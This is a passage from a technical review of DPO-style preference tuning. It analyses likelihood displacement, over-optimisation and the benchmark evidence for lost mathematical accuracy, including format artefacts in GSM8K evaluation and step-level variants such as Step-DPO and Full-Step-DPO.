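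This is lowest at $m = 0$, which only requires the first two answers to be equally probable. All of these models minimise the loss:

| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (not in the data) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Avoids answer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Favours answer 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.693 |

An explicit KL penalty would distinguish between them. In RLHF, if all three answers had the same reward, the reference model would be the only optimal one.

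The contradiction is included to give the DPO loss an actual minimum. There would be room for the third answer without it, because a single consistent pair also fixes only the margin.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises drift only on answers in the dataset. If, for every answer in the dataset, some answer outside it has at least as high a reward, the best model under this objective gives each dataset answer at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Mathematics easily meets this condition, since most problems have correct solutions outside the dataset. But this bound holds at the optimum, which gradient descent may never reach.

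Nguyen and colleagues approach the same weakness from the start of training. Let $\rho$ be the log ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that the margin is $\beta\rho$. While $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last term discourages the model from moving away from the reference model. If the answers were sampled from the current model, the last term's gradient would match that of a KL penalty, up to a constant. When the answers come from the reference model, the two gradients differ, and Nguyen and colleagues show that the last term's gradient then includes a part that lowers the probability of both answers, more strongly the further the model has moved.

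The other part of the gradient, though, raises the probability of answers that have become less likely. If all the answers have lost the same amount, the two parts cancel exactly, so the restraining term neither causes nor prevents a shared fall in probability.

None of these arguments shows that training will converge to a bad solution. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a toy decision tree, where a small recurrent network picks one of three actions at each of three steps, so there are 27 possible sequences. They trained the network to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC.

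A substantial share of the probability moved outside the pair, mostly to a few sequences. With DPO, the chosen sequence kept much of its probability in one run, but repeated runs divided the probability differently, as one would expect from a loss with many solutions.

The experiment shows that probability can shift from sequences in the data to sequences outside it, even in a very simple model. It doesn't show that a separate reward model would have prevented this, because all three losses depend on a margin. The sequences that gained probability were neither good nor bad, so the experiment demonstrates displacement but not a loss of quality.

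### Should chosen answers become less likely anyway?

Rafailov and colleagues draw on the argument in *From r to Q* that preference training should lower the probability of chosen answers if the model has already been through SFT on them, because their average log ratio is then roughly a negative KL divergence. The model can still improve while this probability falls.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, with A the best and C the worst. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model has clearly improved. Yet averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log ratio is

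$$0.5\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.2\log\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx -0.09$$

The result depends heavily on where the chosen answers come from. Suppose instead that each pair consists of two samples from this reference model, and the better one becomes the chosen answer. A is then the chosen answer 75% of the time, B 21% and C 4%, including pairs in which both samples are the same. With these weights, the average log ratio is +0.14, so the same improvement in the model now makes the chosen answers more likely.

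SFT on the chosen answers removes this difference, because it teaches the reference model to give A 75% of the time before DPO begins. The KL argument is therefore reasonable for Rafailov and colleagues' summaries. It's much weaker when the pairs are a model's own correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems and the model hasn't first been fine-tuned on the correct ones. If the correct solutions lose probability in that case, the fall needs another explanation, such as gradient entanglement or squeezing.

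### How far can likelihood fall before quality does?

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen answers' average implicit reward, measured on held-out pairs. The plot again showed a hump, with win rates rising as the chosen answers became less likely, then dropping once the fall was large. They conclude that a decrease in likelihood need not be a problem and is even necessary for improvement.

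"Necessary" is too strong if it means that the fall itself improves the model. By the KL argument, the size of the fall is another measure of how far the model has moved, so the second plot largely repeats the first. A model can't improve without changing, and in this set-up it can hardly change without the chosen answers losing some probability. The plot therefore doesn't show that the fall helped at first or did the damage later.

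Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood more directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each loss, and tracked the log-probabilities of chosen answers in validation data. They then used a reward model to estimate how often the trained models' answers to 433 varied prompts would beat those of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

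The best results came when the likelihood of the chosen answers was moderate. A slight fall in likelihood was associated with more varied output and higher win rates, and a large fall with lower win rates. Neither maximising the likelihood of the chosen answers nor maximising the likelihood gap between chosen and rejected answers produced the best model.

On two factual question-answering tests, however, models that gave the chosen answers a higher likelihood tended to score better. The chat results may therefore not apply to mathematics, where variety is of little use if the answer is wrong.

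Shi and colleagues also found a possible warning sign in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the probability is spread evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win rate. They interpret the rise as the probability of the chosen answers' tokens falling towards that of the alternatives, which makes the output more varied. They interpret the later fall as probability concentrating on a few other tokens.

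*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* measured both phenomena in the same runs, which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The chosen answers' average log ratio was already negative after the first epoch and kept falling. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% lost more in every later one.

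The chosen answers were less likely than at the start both when the model was slightly ahead and when it was far behind, so whether their likelihood had risen or fallen was a poor guide to quality. A loss designed to limit displacement kept the win rate near 51% throughout, which suggests that displacement and over-optimisation are connected. But that loss also treats rejected answers differently, so the comparison doesn't establish that preserving the likelihood of the chosen answers preserved quality.

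### Where the two come apart

Falling likelihood is best seen as a sign that the model has drifted, and drift can eventually lead to over-optimisation. In DPO, falling likelihood and over-optimisation both come from a loss that controls the margin but leaves answers outside the data largely unconstrained. The results can be seriously harmful, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where probability shifted from safe answers to unsafe ones.

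However, either problem can occur without the other. Best-of-n sampling can over-optimise a proxy without changing the language model's parameters, so no training step has made a chosen answer less likely. In the other direction, Llama-3-8B shifted nearly all its probability from the chosen answer, "Yes", to "yes", with no loss of quality.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) provides a less clear-cut case from preference tuning. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preferences about financial filings, using a length-normalised form of DPO with an added SFT term. The chosen answers were about as likely after training as before, and over 96% of the margin came from rejected answers becoming less likely. Yet the model got much worse at sorting questions into five categories, one of the three test tasks.

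| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in correct answers' log-probability per token (16-bit) | Same, in 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields | 97.5% | 97.0% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Writing tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| Sorting questions | 93.8% | 63.6% | 1.47 | 1.59 |

Keeping the chosen answers likely did not protect accuracy. The correct answers to the test questions lost probability, even though there was little or no displacement by the formal definition, which covers only the training pairs.

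Yuan stresses that the size of this loss of probability doesn't explain the lost accuracy, because tool calls lost almost as much probability as sorting but far less accuracy. That comparison uses the 16-bit figures, but the accuracy tests used the 4-bit model. In the 4-bit figures, the falls in probability match the falls in accuracy much more closely. But those figures start 20 steps into training, and three tasks are too few to establish whether the lost probability explains the lost accuracy.

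It's also doubtful that this was over-optimisation. Sorting accuracy had already fallen by the first checkpoint, with no initial rise. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical prose, while the sorting task required only a label, so the model may have lost an ability that the pairs didn't test. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term, so it's unclear whether that term, the push against rejected answers or the push towards chosen ones caused the drop.

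## How much mathematical ability is lost when models are tuned on general chat preferences?

General chat pairs mostly reward helpful, well-written answers, and few test a calculation, so training on them could harm mathematics much as Yuan's financial pairs harmed question sorting. Reported changes in GSM8K scores range from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 14, and two groups that used the same model, methods and datasets got opposite results.

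### The SimPO comparison

Meng and colleagues compiled the fullest early record in 2024, when they compared SimPO with eight other preference-tuning methods. They used two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and trained each in two settings:

- In the Base setting, they fine-tuned the raw model on ordinary conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's own preference pairs.
- In the Instruct setting, they started from the chat model that the developer had released and had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst became the pair.

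The GSM8K prompt contained five solved problems followed by the one to solve. The table gives accuracy for six of the nine methods. R-DPO is DPO with a correction for length, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. CPO and ORPO use no reference model and add an SFT term.

| Method | SFT term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
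| Before preference tuning | – | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | No | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | No | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| R-DPO | No | 18.1% | 37.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
| KTO | No | 38.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| CPO | Yes | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% |
| ORPO | Yes | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% |

Llama-3-Instruct was the best model at mathematics before preference tuning. DPO lowered its score by nearly one problem in five, and R-DPO lowered it by one in four. Scores near 50% on this test have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain drops this large.

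The decline in mathematics did not show up on other benchmarks, and a developer who checked only MMLU and AlpacaEval 2 would have considered the training a clear success. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-Instruct stayed within 1.5 points of its starting score under all nine methods. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length. The model's win rate on it rose from 26.0% to 40.3% with DPO and 44.7% with SimPO.

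The effect varied by method and model, and some methods raised accuracy. On Mistral-Base, KTO raised it by 10 points and ORPO by 14, while RRHF, a ranking method with an SFT term, cut it from 28.1% to 4.8%. Mistral-Instruct hardly changed under DPO and lost at most 5.2 points under any method.

### Does the loss persist in newer models?

Newer results for DPO and SimPO mostly show no loss. When Meng and colleagues applied both methods to Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model, its mathematical accuracy held steady while its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and 72.4% with SimPO. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (October 2026) tested a DPO variant that adjusts β during training to stop the learning signal from fading. They found no consistent loss for their own method. Their tables cover Llama3-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B, and also include DPO and SimPO.

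Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give figures for Llama-3-Instruct in *RePO*. Their method resembles SimPO but ignores a pair once its margin passes a threshold.

| Source | Model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama3-8B, same recipe | 49.2% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
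| Meng and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, no solved examples in the prompt | 87.4% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-Instruct, better preference labels | 68.7% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-Instruct, same labels | 68.7% | 73.0% | 71.3% |

The first two rows are the most puzzling. Both groups started from the same raw Llama 3 model, fine-tuned it on the same conversations and trained it on UltraFeedback for one pass, yet SimPO lost 15 points in one row and gained 3 in the other. The difference in learning r ​​ates seems too small to explain the gap, since Meng and colleagues used 6 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO and Qu and colleagues' standard rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷.

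Qu and colleagues also tested the models that Meng and colleagues had released, which could have shown why the two groups' results differ. But they describe the results only as "highly similar", without giving scores or making clear what the results were similar to. If the released SimPO model scored about 52% in their test, the difference comes from how the two groups ran the test, and if it scored about 32%, the difference comes from the training.

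The last two rows have a different problem. Wu and colleagues probably copied their starting score from Meng and colleagues, since the two scores match to two decimal places. If they then measured their own DPO and SimPO models with a different version of the test, the apparent gains could be an artefact, because the starting model might also have scored higher on that version.

The same doubt applies to RePO's result. In the original Llama-3-Instruct setting, RePO scored 66.5% on GSM8K, only 2.2 points below the starting model, and its chat score was slightly better than SimPO's. If these results are right, RePO improves chat with almost no loss in mathematics, without using an SFT term. But the scores for all the other methods in that comparison are identical to Meng and colleagues' figures, and the paper's text contradicts its table by describing 66.5% as lower than the scores of SimPO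 and R-DPO.

Two studies of other models support the more optimistic picture. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the GSM8K accuracy of SmolLM-3-3B from 59.2% to 62.5%. The other datasets all raised it too, to between 61.1% and 67.3%. With UltraFeedback, the loss was on MMLU, which fell from 54.2% to 50.2%, the reverse of what happened to Llama-3-Instruct. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which tests ways of selecting preference pairs, includes two SimPO runs that gained about 4 points on GSM8K and at least 50 on AlpacaEval 2. A model's chat behaviour can therefore change a lot without its arithmetic getting worse.

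Newer models aren't immune, however. ORPO took Qwen3-8B from 82.2% to 67.5% in Qu and colleagues' tests, and R-DPO cost Llama3-8B almost 10 points.

### Does likelihood displacement explain the drops?

Meng and colleagues suggested several possible causes: displacement, the training data, the hyperparameters, and a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the plain text used in testing. For displacement, they cited the Smaug paper's example of 2 + 2 = 4 against 2 + 2 = 5.

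That example fits UltraFeedback poorly, because most of its pairs are not near-identical calculations. Applying the argument to UltraFeedback also requires assuming that a fall in the probability of chosen chat answers spreads to correct solutions of problems outside the dataset. Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's target margin lowered the average log-probability of chosen answers on held-out chat data. But they didn't report GSM8K scores for those runs, so their results show displacement but don't link it to mathematics.

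The best hint of a link comes from adding an SFT term to SimPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the SFT term. Meng and colleagues tried this loss on Llama-3-Instruct, with pairs that a stronger reward model had labelled. GSM8K accuracy was 68.7% before training, 55.7% after plain SimPO and 64.1% after SimPO with the SFT term, so the term prevented about two-thirds of the drop in accuracy.

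Adding the SFT term also lowered chat quality substantially. Plain SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 53.7%, but SimPO with the SFT term reached only 41.4%, losing nearly half of the gain.

The nine methods in the original experiment show a similar pattern in both Llama 3 settings, where all four with an SFT term (CPO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF) ended with higher GSM8K scores than any of the five without one. The pattern does not hold for Mistral-Base, where RRHF scored lowest and KTO, which has no SFT term, scored second highest.

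These results don't prove that displacement caused the losses. Meng and colleagues didn't report the log-probabilities of chosen answers, or of correct GSM8K solutions, with and without the SFT term. The term also does more than keep the chosen answers likely. In the Instruct setting, the model wrote those answers itself, so imitating them keeps its behaviour in general close to where it started, including its style and how it lays out calculations.

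Across the nine methods for Llama-3-Instruct, those with higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates tended to have lower GSM8K accuracy (correlation −0.91). The methods with an SFT term lost little mathematical accuracy but also gained little in chat, perhaps because they changed the model less. In Mistral-Base, the correlation between chat and mathematics scores is only −0.19.

A gentler learning rate protected mathematics without any SFT term. Users of the released SimPO models had complained about lost abilities, so Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct again at lower rates. This time they tested it without solved examples in the prompt, using a different test program called ZeroEval:

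| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the learning rate used for the released model kept the GSM8K score almost 20 points higher but lowered the chat score by 9 points. Adding the SFT term kept GSM8K 8 points higher but lowered chat by 12. The two comparisons use different versions of the test, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the lower learning rate looks like a much better trade-off. At the highest rate, MMLU fell too, by 7 points, so the damage extended beyond mathematics.

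Displacement could still be involved, since smaller steps also reduce the total fall in the probability of chosen answers. But the results fit equally well with a broader explanation, that aggressive training makes the model forget skills that the training data doesn't use. Meng and colleagues called the damage at the high rate catastrophic forgetting. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that had moved equally far from the reference model but gave the chosen answers different probabilities.

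Qu and colleagues' results fit poorly with the displacement account. On Llama3-8B, the three methods with an SFT term (CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF) lowered the model's score, whereas DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO raised it. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's chosen answers come from other models, so an SFT term trains the model to imitate them instead of preserving its own behaviour. But the methods with an SFT term did best when Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Base on the same kind of data.

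The loss depends partly on the choice of data and labels. When Meng and colleagues switched to the stronger reward model for labelling, Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 66.4% after KTO and from 49.8% to 54.5% after DPO. The preference pairs still came from the same chat prompts, so better labels recovered some of the loss without targeting mathematics.

The gains in chat quality may also be less reliable than they look. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, Llama-3-Base originally scored 3.3% before preference tuning and 23.4% after SimPO. Qu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the released models again, because the original judge was no longer available. This time the model without preference tuning scored 26.4% and the SimPO model scored 20.1%. How much the SFT term lowers chat quality therefore depends on which model is the judge.

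### Lost ability or a changed answer format?

On GSM8K, a model gets credit for a correct calculation only if it finishes its solution and puts the answer where the test program checks for it. Preference tuning changes how models write, so it can lower the score without affecting the ability to calculate.

One version of this problem affected Hugging Face's widely used public leaderboard. Its GSM8K test cut off an answer as soon as the model wrote a colon. In one example from the site discussion *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a model had to average three typing speeds. It correctly calculated the third speed as 57 words per minute, then wrote that it would "add the three speeds and divide by 3:". The test program stopped it there and marked the answer wrong, but without the cut-off the model went on to give the correct average of 52.

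A developer at Abacus.AI, the company behind the Smaug paper, measured the effect. ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, reported scores for two Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters:

| Model | With the colon rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% |

The Smaug model scored 18 points below Meta's own chat model in mathematics with the rule and 2 points below without it, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent deficit came from punctuation. The leaderboard's staff replied that the problem tended to affect more verbose models, and that they had frozen the test to keep conditions the same for every model.

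Meng and colleagues evaluated their models on the leaderboard's tasks, but it's unclear whether their GSM8K tests included the colon rule. If they did, the rule could account for much of the pattern in their results. Chat training could encourage answers with more headings, lists and introductory phrases, which tend to use colons. MMLU would be largely unaffected because its answers are single letters, and an SFT term would help by preserving the model's original style. So the benefit of the SFT term doesn't show that the model had lost any mathematical ability.

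The chat template may also affect the measured loss. Chat models are trained with special markers around each message, and the leaderboard staff said they were still adding support for these templates to the test program. A model that behaves well in a conversation may behave differently when it gets five solved problems as plain text. Preference tuning could widen that difference, since all of its training uses the template.

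But formatting in the leaderboard's test can't explain all of the loss. The released SimPO model also lost 21 points on ZeroEval's version of GSM8K, which uses a separate program and no solved examples. ZeroEval may also fail to read some unusual answers, and Meng and colleagues don't report how many it missed. Still, large drops on two different tests make it more likely that the model lost some real ability, at least at the high learning rate.

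Few studies have measured format errors separately, and their estimates differ widely. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes another variant of DPO, used a program to detect GSM8K solutions with no properly marked final answer, then either extracted the last number or had the model try again. This raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.2% for plain DPO, but from 62.8% to 65.3% for the new variant, which made more formatting errors. Trying again can also fix mathematical mistakes, so these figures may overstate the effect of format.

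*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a much larger effect, though on multiple-choice tests rather than GSM8K. DPO raised the MMLU score of its 30-billion-parameter model by 16 points, largely because the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 34% to 8%. DPO also made the models wordier and much worse at following the instruction to reply with a single letter. A benchmark score can therefore rise or fall by as much as the drops in the SimPO comparison with little change in what the model knows.

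Meng and colleagues' models are public, so checking the original losses directly would take little effort. One could run each Llama 3 model on GSM8K with and without the colon rule and the chat template, then have a person read a sample of the answers marked wrong. Arithmetic mistakes in complete solutions would suggest lost ability, whereas correct working with a missing or misplaced final answer would suggest a change in format.

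## What happens when the preference pairs are themselves mathematical solutions?

Chat preference pairs rarely test calculation, so any harm they do to mathematics is a side effect. Pairs that contrast a correct solution with an incorrect one train the skill that GSM8K measures, so they should raise accuracy, and they often do. But in one experiment, DPO on such pairs lowered a model's GSM8K score by 61 percentage points.

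### Learning from a model's own mistakes

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own solutions to GSM8K's training problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program sorted them by whether the final answer was right. The human-written solution was added to the correct group, so every problem had at least one correct solution. They then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected. Problems that the model always solved were dropped, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

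To the DPO loss they added an NLL (negative log-likelihood) term, which is an SFT term divided by the solution's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

The constant $\alpha$, which was 1 in these experiments, sets the weight of the term. After each round of training, the new model generated solutions for the next round and became the reference model. The researchers used the same procedure on MATH.

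| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% |
| DPO+NLL, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| DPO+NLL, all rounds (four for GSM8K, three for MATH) | 81.6% | 20.8% |

The repeated rounds helped more than extra data alone. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8% accuracy on GSM8K, while a second round with new solutions gave 78.0%.

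During plain DPO on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 6.2 points even though the chosen solutions lost probability, so likelihood displacement can accompany better mathematical performance. With the NLL term, the chosen solutions gained probability and accuracy rose by 17.5 points, which suggests that displacement had limited the gain from DPO.

The NLL term also trains the model to imitate the chosen solutions, which is another possible explanation. SFT alone on those solutions added 9.6 points and DPO added 6.2, for a total of 15.8, a little less than the combined loss achieved. Most of the benefit could therefore be the sum of the gains from imitation and DPO, whether or not displacement does any harm.

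The run that began with SFT is harder to explain this way. DPO lowered that model's GSM8K score from 65.2% to 60.3%, undoing about half of the gain from SFT, and the probability of its chosen solutions fell especially quickly. This is the best evidence in the study that displacement is harmful. The results on MATH fit less well, because plain DPO failed to raise accuracy there even though the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions rose slightly.

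On GSM8K, SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, as expected from gradient entanglement. This weakness of SFT may explain why incorrect solutions are useful in training.

### How a small NLL term can matter

The NLL term looks too weak to make much difference. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen solution's log-probability up with a weight of $0.5\beta$, which is 0.05 here because $\beta$ was 0.1. For a 200-token solution, the NLL term adds 1/200, or 0.005, which makes the upward push only 10% stronger.

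The balance changes as the margin grows, because DPO's two pushes fade and the NLL term does not. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls only if the upward push is between 1.25 and 1.8 times the downward push. With the NLL term, this ratio reaches 1.25 at a margin of about 1.4 and passes 1.8 at about 2.7, where the rejected answer starts to rise too. These thresholds are only illustrative, because real gradients change throughout training, but they show how a term that is negligible at first can later determine whether the chosen solutions gain or lose probability.

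### One method, four very different results

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, reported much larger losses. They applied DPO to four models that had already undergone SFT on mathematical solutions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and AddSub (395 simple addition and subtraction problems) before and after DPO.

| Starting model | GSM8K | MATH | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7% → 70.7% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 86.6% → 53.4% |
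| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5% → 62.3% | 32.6% → 23.4% | 88.4% → 60.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4% → 87.3% | 51.7% → 51.7% | 87.6% → 86.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3% → 27.3% | 53.9% → 20.0% | 92.7% → 25.6% |

Qwen's similar scores on easy and hard tests after DPO suggest a basic failure, such as rambling or not giving a readable final answer, rather than a loss of advanced reasoning. Before DPO, the model scored between 54% and 94% on GSM8K, MATH and five sets of simpler word problems. Afterwards, it scored between 20% and about 30% on these tests. If it had only become worse at difficult reasoning, it should still have been able to add and subtract. MetaMath-Mistral shows a milder version of the pattern, losing 33 points on AddSub but only 7 on GSM8K.

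Xu and colleagues don't report log-probabilities or show any of the DPO models' answers, so we can't tell whether displacement caused the collapse. They also don't give separate settings for DPO. Their own method used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one pass over up to 16 pairs for each of roughly 10,000 problems. If they trained all four DPO models with the same settings, those settings alone can't explain why one model collapsed and another improved slightly.

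The starting models don't easily explain the result either. DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT and Qwen2-7B-SFT were trained on the same two synthetic datasets and scored within two points of each other on GSM8K before DPO. With only one reported run per model, the 61-point loss could even be due to chance.

### The case for judging individual steps

A popular explanation for DPO's poor results in mathematics is that it rejects whole solutions. If a model solves the first four steps of a problem correctly and makes a mistake in the fifth, DPO lowers the probability of all five. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as a failure to assign credit to individual steps.

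The argument is weaker when a model has written many solutions to each problem, because good steps then appear in chosen solutions as well as rejected ones. Suppose half the solutions begin with step A and half with step B. Of those that begin with A, 60% reach the right answer, compared with 20% of those that begin with B. Step A therefore begins 75% of the correct solutions but only 33% of the incorrect ones. If the pairs are random, DPO will at first push A up more often than down. The pairs that push A down add noise to the training signal without reversing it, though the noise could still be serious with long solutions or few samples.

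Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the problem by applying the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of single steps. A stronger model such as GPT-4 finds the first mistake in a solution. The correct steps before it become part of the prompt, a correct next step becomes the chosen answer, and the incorrect step becomes the rejected one.

Step-DPO may also reduce displacement. In the earlier apples example, displacement came from the shared words after the wrong number. A Step-DPO pair ends with the mistaken step, so much less shared text follows the error. Part of the benefit of step-level training could therefore come from shorter pairs rather than better credit assignment.

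Full-Step-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, goes back to whole solutions but gives each step its own weight. A separate network, called a process reward model, gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights are

$$\alpha_i^{\text{chosen}} = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^{\text{rejected}} = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much the scores matter. High-scoring steps in a chosen solution get a stronger upward push, and low-scoring steps in a rejected one get a stronger downward push.

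Training the process reward model needs no human or GPT-4 labels. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem, then labelled every step of a correct solution as good and every step of an incorrect one as bad. Like whole-solution DPO, this method wrongly treats correct early steps as bad when they appear in an incorrect solution. The network can still learn which steps tend to lead to right answers, for the same reason that DPO tends to push step A up.

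| Starting model | GSM8K before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 70.7% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5% | 62.3% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3% | 27.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

Step-DPO's gains on the last two models are too small to distinguish from chance. Full-Step-DPO did better and also raised every model's MATH score by 1.5 to 2.4 points. Neither method caused anything close to Qwen's collapse under DPO.

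It's doubtful, however, that weighting the steps prevented the collapse. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, as in these runs, no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a problem asks how much Mike spent on car parts. A model correctly adds the price of his speakers and tyres, a step that scores 0.93. It then works out the price of some CDs he decided not to buy, a step that scores 0.36. If this were a rejected solution, the mistaken step would get only 1.33 times the weight of the correct one.

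The change from a 61-point loss to a 1-point gain is more likely to come from normalisation than from such mild weighting. The weights within each solution sum to one, so a rejected solution with many steps doesn't get more total weight than a short chosen one. Xu and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to DPO when $\gamma$ is close to zero, but the normalised weights would still make it different. The DPO runs may also have used different pairs or settings.

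Other work supports the general idea of concentrating on particular steps. *GPO* (2025) identifies critical steps and applies preference training there. This raised every score by 1 to 7 points in the paper's comparison with plain DPO.

### Does it matter who wrote the solutions?

The pairs in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* came almost entirely from the model being trained. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that DPO is much safer with on-policy pairs like these. The title refers to three effects they attribute to DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected answers, degradation into only suppressing those answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the data.

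Yan and colleagues' theory relies on the same asymmetry as Feng and colleagues' and faces the same objection, because the asymmetry disappears when changes are measured in log-probability. In their own appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients for individual token scores are similar in size for chosen and rejected answers.

They also trained a toy network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. Four responses appear in the data as chosen, four appear as rejected, and two never appear. The chosen responses became more probable at first, but after hundreds of passes over the data their probability began to fall, and the two unseen responses gained probability. The effects were mildest when chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, which represented on-policy data, rather than 0.02.

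For a more realistic test, Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on 5,826 pairs of solutions to MATH problems. The on-policy solutions came from the 33B model, which was trained on the same data as the 13B model. The off-policy chosen answers were MATH's official solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the results, and the last two columns show how often both the answer and the reasoning were correct.

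| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen log-probability per token (13B) | Rejected log-probability per token (13B) | Correct, 13B | Correct, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 6.0% | 25.7% |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 7.9% | 29.9% |
| MATH | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 4.3% | 28.2% |
| MATH | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 3.2% | 28.6% |

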